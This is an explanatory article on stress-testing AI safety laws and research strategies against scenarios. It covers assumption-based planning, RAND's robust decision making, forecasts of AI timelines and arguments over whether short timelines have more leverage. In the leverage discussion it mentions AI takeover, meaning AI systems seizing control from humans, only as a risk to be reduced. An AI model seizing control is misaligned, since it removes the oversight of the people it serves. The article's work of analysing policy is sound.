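# Stress-testing AI strategies and policies against sets of scenarios

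## What a scenario stress test is

A scenario stress test checks how an existing plan, such as a law, a company's safety policy or a research agenda, would perform in each of several possible futures. Testers describe a handful of futures and look for the ones in which the plan would fail. They then repair the plan or choose another course that does acceptably in most of the futures. Futures practitioners, who run such exercises for companies and governments, also call this wind-tunnelling.

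Suppose an AI safety law requires any developer who uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model to check it for dangerous abilities before release. The drafters chose this rule because the most capable models came from the largest training runs, and it works in the year they write it. But it could fail in a future where developers make most of their gains after training. This future requires no exotic assumptions. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) counts four drivers of progress, two of which come into play once a model exists. These are test-time compute, which means letting the model work longer on a problem, and agent scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools and acts in many steps. A developer could run a mid-sized model from below the legal threshold for days inside good scaffolding and get the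 abilities the drafters were worried about, without breaking the law or having to check the model.

That future is a scenario, a description of one way things could go. Testers use scenarios to try out a plan, not to forecast. A scenario set for this law might include one future in which training runs keep growing and keep producing better models, one in which the gains come after training, as above, and one in which progress stalls and the checks bring little benefit for the money they cost. The drafters also have several options, the courses of action that a stress test compares. They could keep the threshold as it is, keep it but let a regulator move it every year, or attach the duties to measured abilities instead of computation.

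Suppose they agree beforehand that an acceptable result means developers check every dangerous model before release, at a cost small firms can afford. The fixed threshold meets that standard in the first scenario and misses it in the second. An option is robust if it performs acceptably, by a standard set in advance, across most or all of the scenarios in the set. A drafter who picks the standard after seeing the results can call nearly anything robust. Lempert and Popper, analysts at the American research institute RAND, use the word in a more comparative sense, for an action that does reasonably well next to the alternatives, whichever future arrives. Read loosely, that would include the least bad of three poor laws, so the absolute standard seems better for a safety law.

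The movable threshold is an adaptive option, meaning that it is designed to be changed as policymakers learn more. Being adaptive is separate from being robust. A duty based on measured abilities might work in all three futures without changes, while a movable threshold fails if the regulator always moves it two years late.

If everyone agreed that the second scenario had a 5 per cent chance, the drafters could weigh the expected harm against the drawbacks of a broader law. Often there is no such agreement. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on the model that produces them. For example, someone who thinks training computation drives nearly all progress and someone who thinks scaffolding does will disagree about what causes progress before they discuss probabilities.

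### Forecasts, stories and model tests

In a scenario stress test, the tester supposes that an event has happened and works out how the plan would fare, whereas a forecaster estimates how likely the event is. *The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) distinguishes the two on the grounds that forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system works in a fixed way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes.

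Kees van der Heijden goes further in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*. He argues that probability has meaning only for events that belong to a set with known statistics, such as weather or dice. Because strategy concerns one-off events, he calls an expert's probability for one of them "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless". This is too strong, because anyone can score a forecaster's record over many questions, as Todd did for AI, even though a single probability for a single event can't be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

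A harder problem is that lawmakers need answers to conditional questions, such as what would change if they adopted a rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, a test about a year earlier found AI forecasters significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts consulted still rated AI forecasters below top human forecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If governments pass strict laws mainly when things are already going wrong, strict laws will be correlated with bad outcomes they did not cause.

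The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* provides scenarios but does not test a plan against them, so it is only part of a stress test. The institute asked its panel about the world under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. Experts forecast 1.65 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 in the slow scenario and 500,000 in the rapid one. To stress-test its own programme, a health ministry would still have to work out how the programme would perform in both scenarios.

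Writing scenarios is likewise only part of a stress test. A vivid account of the next few years, such as AI 2027 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supplies the conditions for testing a plan. Van der Heijden complains that many workshops stop once the scenarios are written, leaving the "So what?" question unanswered, and that the frustration has put people off the method.

Engineers also use the term "stress-testing" for tests of AI models themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of results from such tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, describes the chart as showing the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent, where length is the time a human would need. Such measurements can help a tester choose scenarios, but they cannot reveal a gap in a law, because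 the imaginary threshold would still be in the wrong place even if every model test were accurate.

### From Shell to government toolkits

The oil company Shell began developing its scenario method in the late 1960s. Aalto University's *Scenario thinking* tells the usual story: the 1973 oil crisis caught most companies unprepared, while Shell had not predicted the crisis but had already thought it through. People who teach the method favour this story, but mental readiness is hard to verify. It is clearer that Shell's own staff spread the practice. The magazine strategy+business names Peter Schwartz, Arie de Geus and van der Heijden among the former planning officials who popularised it. Wiley, which published van der Heijden's *Scenarios* in 1996, says he had been in charge of scenario planning at Shell.

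The test's other name comes from his comparison with a wind tunnel. An aircraft must climb, cruise, land and cope with crosswinds, and its behaviour is too complex to derive from equations alone. So designers build a model, test it in a tunnel under varied conditions, measure the results, modify the model and test again. The strategy corresponds to the model aircraft and the scenarios to the conditions. Designers keep the tunnel ready after the design is finished because they expect to make further changes.

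The wind tunnel analogy is weak in one respect, because a tunnel test produces a physical measurement, whereas a scenario test produces the participants' judgement. Van der Heijden also limits the test conditions to those that are practical as planning assumptions, and gives worldwide nuclear conflict as an example that few organisations would include. A shipping firm can accept that limit, but anyone testing a plan against AI catastrophe cannot, because the extreme cases are the reason the plan exists.

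RAND's approach started from different problems. In the early 1990s, Lempert was working on climate change and Popper on the transition of eastern Europe's communist societies to market economies, and neither could find predictions that all sides would accept. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking what an imperfect computer model is good for. Their work led to Robust Decision Making, in which a computer searches for futures where a proposed strategy does badly. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, in a fast-changing world. The method differs most clearly from Shell's practice in scale, because a computer can run through an enormous number of variations, while a workshop can handle about four stories.

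Governments adopted the workshop version. GO-Science lists policy stress-testing as one of twelve tools and allots an afternoon to it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends it for choosing a preferred policy as well as for fixing one. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) applies it to development programmes before they start.

### How far apart AI forecasts are

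People who plan for AI argue a lot about timelines, their estimates of when AI systems will be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The earliest dates among serious forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The blogger thezvi responded with a more cautious forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) relays the view of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Forecasts from larger groups come from the AI Impacts survey of published researchers, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, and from the standing panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Below, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and superforecasters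 are people with unusually good records at prediction.

| Source | Date of estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | Late 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
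| Free Press Journal, on Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024, published September 2026 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024, published September 2026 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
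| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI: beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |

Much of this spread comes from definitions. The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large. The gap between the AI Futures forecast and that of the panel's experts is 23 years. The panel's definition is demanding, since it requires the system to outdo those professionals on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

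Its condition matters as well. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do, the chance of its having happened is 25 per cent by 2039, half by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying through gives roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent. Without the condition, then, even odds arrive some time after 2050. (Medians from a panel do not combine exactly, so this is only a guide.)

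The estimates also change faster than most laws. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. By November the whole group expected one in 2027, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They infer from that report that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

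Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important data as proprietary. Naam uses figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google and reaches nearly the opposite view. He finds that the length of task AI handled at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released the same detail. The two camps therefore rely on different companies' records, and outsiders cannot inspect the most important part of one of them, which makes this a fairly pure case of deep uncertainty.

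Past accuracy somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. The panel's own forecast also looks too slow. Experts expected the longest task a model could complete with 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But 18 months of predictions are not enough to settle whether the last and hardest abilities will arrive in 2028 or 2050.

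thezvi draws the practical conclusion. A plan that presumes more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, and so is one that stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if the year passes quietly. A planner can accept both statements without choosing a date.

### The steps in order

1. **State the plan.** The drafters of the imaginary law write down what it is for, what it takes for granted (that dangerous abilities need a large training run) and what result would count as failure.
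2. **Choose the futures.** They pick scenarios that differ in ways that matter to this law. Van der Heijden doubts that scenarios made for someone else will serve; GO-Science allows ready-made ones when time is short.
3. **Test.** They put the law into each future and record where it fails. GO-Science warns against changing a scenario to make the policy look better.
4. **Compare.** They run the other options through the same futures and hold them to the same standard.
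5. **Revise.** They mend the weak points and test the new version, which may fail somewhere the old one did not.
6. **Decide.** Whoever has authority over the law adopts an option, rejects it, or keeps it as a contingency plan for the futures in which it works.

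## Stating the plan, its assumptions and what would count as failure

The drafters of the imaginary AI law agreed that it would succeed if developers checked every dangerous model before release, at a cost small firms can afford. Two testers could test the law against the same scenario and still disagree about whether it had met that standard. One might call a model dangerous if it helps a novice make a biological weapon, the other only if it helps an expert, and neither knows what a small firm can afford. To get a test result that both have to accept, the drafters must write down who acts, what they do, by what date, what the law should achieve, and the level below which the outcome counts as failure.

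The plan might read as follows, with invented numbers. From January 2028, any developer that trains a model with more than the set amount of computation must test whether it helps novices make biological weapons, and send the results to the regulator 30 days before release. The law is meant to prevent any model with this ability from reaching the public untested. It has failed if developers release more than one such model untested before 2031, or if testing costs a firm of under 50 people more than 5 per cent of its annual budget. Real drafters would argue over every figure, and they should agree on them before the stress test.

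Some strategies are hard to test this way because they contain no choices. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, describes trying the method on a ranked list of every equipment upgrade the Army might want, drawn up without a cost limit. The RAND team found only very general assumptions in the list, since it covered just about anything that could happen. After the Army had cut it to fit a budget, the team judged it ready for the method. An AI strategy that promises to promote innovation and protect the public resembles the first list. It becomes testable once a minister has to say how long a delay to a release is acceptable for a given gain in safety.

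The assumptions behind a plan need failure conditions too. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes that company boards keep a register of the assumptions behind an AI strategy. Each entry has a "falsification condition", an observation that would show the assumption to be false, and a grade for its evidence, such as tested, inferred, asserted or contradicted. The strategy's owners may correct factual errors in the findings but may not narrow the scope or soften the conclusions. That rule is sensible for laws as well, though Janssen acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme empirically. A false assumption does not necessarily mean that the plan has failed. For example, dangerous abilities might turn out not to need large training runs, but the law could still succeed because developers, afraid of lawsuits, test everything.

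### Dewar's five steps

RAND developed assumption-based planning for an Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extrapolating from trends, but after the Soviet empire collapsed, they had no trends they could trust. James Dewar and his colleagues started instead from the Army's existing plan and identified the assumptions behind it.

A plan's load-bearing assumptions are those whose negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The 1993 report *Assumption-Based Planning* called them "important", and Dewar's later book of the same title changed the word to "load-bearing". The Army spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but its assumption that it would do so was not load-bearing, because it would have operated in much the same way alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing,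 because the whole concept of operations depended on them.

Dewar and colleagues advise looking for sentences that record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" implies something about the world that makes attacking a good idea, whereas a promise to produce excellent soldiers implies nothing, since no army would plan to produce bad ones. They also interviewed the people who wrote the Army's concept and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine sample assumptions printed in the report, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing.

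Someone who tests a law by reading it can miss the assumptions it depends on. The text of the imaginary bill gives a computation threshold, but it probably mentions neither the belief that dangerous abilities need a large training run nor whether the regulator can hire people who understand the test results. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends that everyone involved in AI policy flag such beliefs as assumptions. Its example is a government action that only works if AI performance keeps growing linearly.

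**Identifying vulnerable assumptions.** An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. The period must be limited because every assumption is vulnerable given unlimited time. To draw Army and RAND experts' attention away from current events, Dewar's team told them to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should look like. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible. Of the 16 people who started the exercise, 14 finished. The team matched their questions with the 23 assumptions and selected four pairs to pursue. One paired the assumption that the United States would keep at least rough parity in long-range weapons with the question of whether any nation now had a threatening military force.

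The plan should also include **signposts**, which are observable signs that an assumption is failing. For the law, one signpost would be a model trained below the threshold that does as well on the danger tests as models trained above it.

Dewar calls an action that protects an assumption a shaping action. If the law depends on a competent regulator, for example, the government can pay the regulator's technical staff more. It has much less influence over whether dangerous abilities keep needing large training runs.

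A **hedging action** prepares for the assumption to fail anyway. The drafters imagine that it has failed, work out what they would wish they had done, and do now whatever cannot wait. For example, they might give the regulator a power, held in reserve, to impose duties based on AI systems' measured abilities, and fund the necessary tests so that they are ready if the power is used.

Protecting an assumption and hedging against its failure are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Dewar and colleagues describe Shell testing its assumption that oil prices would stay high, and class the company's research into a cleaner, more expensive petrol as a shaping action. The research looks more like a hedge, because the new petrol could not keep oil prices high but gave Shell something to sell at a premium if they fell. The distinction matters when the two kinds of action interfere with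 each other. Someone facing a wild animal, for example, should stand firm and look fierce, but may provoke an attack by backing away to get a head start. Similarly, a regulator that publicly drafts a replacement for the threshold may encourage developers to stop taking the threshold seriously.

A planner can't do everything at once, so the 1993 report gives a test for which actions can wait. An action can wait if warning that the assumption is failing will come early enough for the action to take effect. It can also wait if there will be no warning but the action is quick. Otherwise the planner should consider it for the near term. For example, if good tests of dangerous abilities take two years to build, and the small but dangerous model would appear only six months before others like it, the government should start building the tests before it sees any sign of trouble.

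The weakest part of the method, for AI at least, is that it breaks assumptions one at a time. Ten possible failures give 1,023 combinations (2^*M* − 1 for *M* failures), and Dewar and colleagues decided that examining them all would paralyse the planners, so they make an exception only for combinations whose effects clearly need attention. These may be common in AI policy, since one cause can break several assumptions together. Faster progress could shift the gains to after training, outpace the regulator's staff and shorten the warning in the same year. A law that survives each of these separately might not survive all three. Grouping assumptions by what would break them lets planners test for such joint failures while keeping the number of tests manageable.

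Dewar admits that prevented surprises are hard to measure, and offers two cases. In 1987 his team pointed out that a proposed Army doctrine assumed, without saying so, that America would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address this. In late 2000 they told a manufacturer that its plans assumed an endless boom, but the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. These cases are good evidence that the method finds assumptions planners have missed, but poor evidence that it makes plans turn out better, because the American lead held and the manufacturer didn't have enough time to use the warning.

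### Levers, uncertainties, relationships and measures

Once the drafters know what the law assumes, they need to set out those assumptions so that someone else can run the test. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, sorts the material under four headings, often abbreviated to XLRM, with X for the uncertainties. The right-hand column below applies them to the imaginary law.

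| Heading | Meaning | The imaginary law |
|---|---|---|
| Levers (L) | Near-term actions open to the decision-makers | A fixed computation threshold; a threshold the regulator moves every year; duties attached to measured abilities |
| Uncertainties (X) | Factors outside their control that may decide whether a strategy works | How much progress comes after training; what danger tests will cost; how many developers there will be |
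| Relationships (R) | How the levers and uncertainties combine to produce results | How training computation, running time and scaffolding together make a model dangerous; how the cost of testing affects small firms |
| Measures (M) | The standards for ranking results | Dangerous models released untested before 2031; testing cost as a share of a small firm's budget |

Where an entry belongs in the table depends on who is using it, which is another reason to name the actor first. For example, the regulator's hiring budget is a lever for the legislature but an uncertainty for the regulator. People who disagree about what drives AI progress can still agree on every row except the relationships, and the drafters can then run the test once with each side's version of that row.

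The measures involve value judgements. In RAND's example, which covers a century of economic growth and environmental protection, the measures are improvements in income per head, longevity and environmental quality. The user must choose how much weight to give rich countries against poor ones, and how much to discount the future. For the law, someone has to decide how much extra cost to small firms is worth one fewer untested model.

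A short list of levers also limits what a test can show. The RAND study started with only one, a pollution tax, and says that a list this short cannot support policy conclusions. Drafters who test only their favourite threshold will learn where it fails, but not whether another rule would have done better.

### What five American proposals take for granted

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) looked for the assumptions in five real proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. They are OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to risk; *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups; *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 scholars; California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed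 in 2024; and a framework from four US senators for reducing extreme risks.

The team asked four questions about each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They then derived assumptions from how the answers fit together. Under SB 1047, for example, outside auditors (who) check developers' compliance (how), so the bill can work only if such auditors exist and have the capacity and access to do this. Comparing the tools with the aims reveals a different kind of assumption, that the tools would achieve those aims. The reasons for governing show which risks the proposal treats as important and who should have the main responsibility for oversight.

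An assumption counts as shared if at least two proposals rely on it. The table lists some shared assumptions, with the doubts that CSET itself raises about them.

| Assumption | Proposals relying on it | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 of 5 | The channels still need research and funding |
| Government has the talent for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 of 5 | The United States is short of people with scientific and technical training |
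| Outside auditors have the capacity and access to audit AI systems | 4 of 5 | Auditors often lack independence, and some audit standards are badly defined |
| Frameworks for reporting incidents are necessary | 3 of 5 | The frameworks have no standard form, and few organisations use them |
| Watermarks or other marks of origin are effective | 2 or 3 of 5 | Researchers dispute how well they hold up in practice |

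The proposals are most alike on people and processes and differ most on which techniques reduce harm. Some of the apparent disagreement arises only because some proposals don't address a topic. For example, OpenAI, SB 1047 and the senators rely on preventing the theft of models, while the scholars and the civil society groups do not mention it, and Narayanan and colleagues warn against treating an omission as a rejection. The proposals do disagree about oversight, which OpenAI's document leaves mainly to industry and the other four give mainly to government. The scholars also want licences for frontier models, which SB 1047 did not require, and only SB 1047 depended on developers being able to shut a model down completely.

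CSET does not stress-test the proposals. It does not judge their merits or put them into scenarios, and it leaves resilience across scenarios outside its scope. It also leaves out when to govern, because the proposals seldom give the order in which things should happen. CSET acknowledges that this leaves unclear whether the proposals' authors thought their assumptions already held or expected them to hold later. Dewar's method requires a date for judging whether an assumption is vulnerable. OpenAI's proposal shows why, because it assigned the work of aligning superintelligent AI to a team that the company disbanded the following year.

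### Whether shared assumptions keep choices open

Narayanan and colleagues use these results to advise policymakers who don't yet know which proposal to adopt. Such policymakers can act now and still keep their options open by investing in conditions that several proposals assume. Money spent on training auditors, for example, would help whichever of the four proposals a legislature eventually chose.

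This works for assumptions that spending can make true, such as an adequate supply of auditors and technical government staff, who are scarce partly because nobody has paid to train them. It does not work for assumptions about how AI develops. SB 1047 and the senators' framework both use a computation threshold to identify risky models, and both rely on reports from companies that provide computing power. If most capability gains start to come after training, public spending cannot make the threshold accurate again. Both proposals would weaken together, and a government that had built its reporting system around the threshold would have fewer options than it thought. CSET concedes that a false shared assumption "could undermine entire governance frameworks", but its advice does not account for this.

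The more proposals share an assumption, the more would be lost if it were false, but their agreement is only weak evidence that it is true. All five proposals date from 2023 and 2024, their authors are largely based in the United States, and CSET notes that the groups behind them may overlap, so the proposals could easily contain the same mistake.

Before spending money on a shared assumption, a policymaker should ask whether the spending could make it true. If it could, CSET's advice is good, within the limits of the five proposals. If not, it is better to watch for signs that the assumption is failing and fund a hedge, such as ability tests that do not depend on how a developer trained the model.

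In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose another way to keep choices open, which is to avoid overregulation in the short term while building up government. They argue that some policies would reduce risk with no meaningful effect on innovation. Their strategy also depends on an assumption, that government will still have time to act once it knows more. It fails if dangerous abilities arrive faster than a legislature can pass a law, which could happen in 2027 under the AI Futures Project's forecast.

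## Choosing the futures: covering many, or planning for those where effort matters most

The drafters of the imaginary AI law know what it assumes and now need futures to test it in. One rule is to cover the plausible range, so that at least one scenario resembles whatever happens. Another is to favour the futures in which the planner's effort would change most, even if they are less likely. Covering the range suits a law, because the law will apply in whichever future arrives. A research institute deciding what its 20 staff should work on has more reason to use the second rule, because work aimed at a future they can't affect is wasted, however likely that future is.

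Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive cover a wide range. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He treats the years between a forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles as credible, and his own interval runs from 3 years to 100, with a median of 2038. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast implied a 28 per cent chance that AI on a par with top experts would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. Under that forecast, someone who prepared only for the next term because it was the most likely would have had a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong period.

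Most published plans for AI safety follow a single path. The blog post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's plan of April 2025 depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 per cent. The post's example of a broader plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which sets out four scenarios and what a good outcome would require in each. The post recommends looking for the paths that depend on the fewest conditions. The number of conditions is only a rough guide, though, since a path that needs one condition with a 10 per cent chance is less likely to succeed than a path that needs four with 90 per cent each.

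### Probability times leverage

The rule that favours futures where effort matters most needs a measure of how much it matters. Leverage is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if a particular scenario came true. The value of an action is then the sum, over all the scenarios, of probability times leverage:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is the action, *s* a scenario, *p*(*s*) the scenario's probability and *L*(*a*, *s*) the action's leverage in that scenario. Suppose an institute gives short timelines a 20 per cent chance and long timelines 80 per cent, and can spend a year's effort in one of three ways. The invented figures below are the percentage points each option would add to the chance of a good outcome.

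| Work | If timelines are short (20%) | If timelines are long (80%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for short timelines | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Specialised for long timelines | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| General | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Long timelines are four times as likely, so work specialised for short ones beats work specialised for long ones only if its leverage is more than four times as great. Here it is only 3.3 times as great. The general option beats both overall, although it is second best in each future.

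It is the best choice only if the chance of short timelines is between about 17 and 25 per cent. Above that range, the institute should specialise in short timelines, and below it, in long ones. Forecasts are too far apart for anyone to know the probability that precisely. Under deep uncertainty, the formula can't give an answer, so planners need a measure that doesn't require probabilities, such as regret.

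### Why short timelines might have more leverage

People who favour planning for short timelines argue first that these scenarios are more neglected. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, only the people already working on the dangers will have had time to do anything about them. If this happens in 2045, governments, philanthropists and a much larger research field may have spent two decades on the problem, so one more researcher would add less.

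Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model of this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI arriving soon, within 20 years, with AI arriving 20 to 70 years out. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one extra researcher is proportional to 1 divided by the total. To compare an extra unit of work on the two cases, he multiplied three ratios:

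- the probability of AI soon against AI later, for which his colleagues' median estimate was 0.22;
- how relevant today's work would be in each case, with a median of 1.5 in favour of soon;
- how much total effort the later problem would receive compared with the sooner one, with a median of 10.

The product is about 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth around three times as much, even though that case was far less likely.

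Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If effort on both problems grows exponentially, someone who raises the total by 1 per cent today has still raised it by 1 per cent at the deadline, whenever that comes. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and the amount of work done so far, and the ratio falls to 0.66, which favours the later case. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

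The inputs are less certain than the medians suggest. Five people estimated the effort ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every term and about 150 with the highest. He also counted anything up to 2035 as "soon", so his result can't help anyone choose between 2027 and 2035, the choice planners now argue about.

A second argument is that planning for short timelines requires anticipating less change. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the same US president, the same leading companies and much the same technology. By 2035, a burst bubble may have bankrupted today's leading companies, China may make its own advanced chips, and AI may use methods nobody has thought of yet. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, so a detailed safety plan from that time would have been for the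 wrong kind of system.

The remaining argument for focusing on short timelines is that they are more dangerous and so leave more danger to remove. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody may be able to prevent disaster in a very dangerous future. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort grows, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the present chance of success. This product is 0.25 when *P* is 50 per cent, 0.09 at 10 or 90 per cent, and about 0.01 at 1 or 99 per cent. Higher risk therefore makes extra effort more valuable for someone who thinks things will probably go well, and less valuable for someone who already expects disaster.

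### MacAskill and Taylor's reply

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the case for prioritizing short timelines. They compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They mainly object that people who compare leverage usually count only how far they could reduce the risk of AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from humans. They argue that how good the future would be if humans kept control also matters, and that this may depend on when AI research is automated.

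The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, puts this into a formula. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* the value of the future if humans avoid it, on a scale from 0 (takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript *b* marks what happens by default and *x* what happens after the best action. Within one timeline scenario, the gain is:

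(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The left-hand term is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be by default. The right-hand term is the improvement to that future multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing an AI-assisted coup, for example, belongs in the right-hand term because the world could avoid AI takeover and still end up under a dictator.

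MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the default value *K*_b by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on humans having avoided AI takeover and every failure in the rows above it.

| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
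| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They avoid errors of reflection and failures to bargain | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's 76 per cent for 2027 combines estimates for China and the United States. Taylor gives China a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a 50 per cent risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. For the United States the figures are 85 and 22 per cent. Together these give a total risk of about 24 per cent, leaving a 76 per cent chance of avoiding that outcome. In the 2045 scenario, the risk of a coup in a dominant United States is much lower, at 7 per cent, but China's chance of dominance is higher, at 50 per cent.

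Taylor and MacAskill both find the 2035 future the most valuable. On Taylor's figures, someone trying to prevent takeover should aim at 2027 instead of 2035 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29 per cent more in the 2027 future. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54 per cent. The note does not weight these results by how probable each future is. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent but does not change the order.

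They conclude that different people should plan for different dates. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably plan for the early scenario, where skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and a slower transition might let them pay for AI systems to do the research. Anyone trying to improve the future beyond preventing takeover should plan for a date closer to 2045, because the world is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare.

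Forethought calls the note rough, and the estimates deserve little weight. Taylor describes most of the probabilities as "illegible guesses". They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable scenario. The biggest drop in Taylor's figures between 2035 and 2045 is in the last row, where MacAskill feels especially unsure. The two agree on the order of the dates, but they worked together, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation. Even if the estimates are wrong, anyone who says short timelines have more leverage has to say what the world would be like after the danger had passed.

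### Whether work for short timelines carries over

The fullest published case for the other side is a comment on Ord's essay. The commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five, and thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Besides citing neglect, familiarity and risk, the commenter argues that people reason better about concrete, nearby problems. The commenter also claims that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well.

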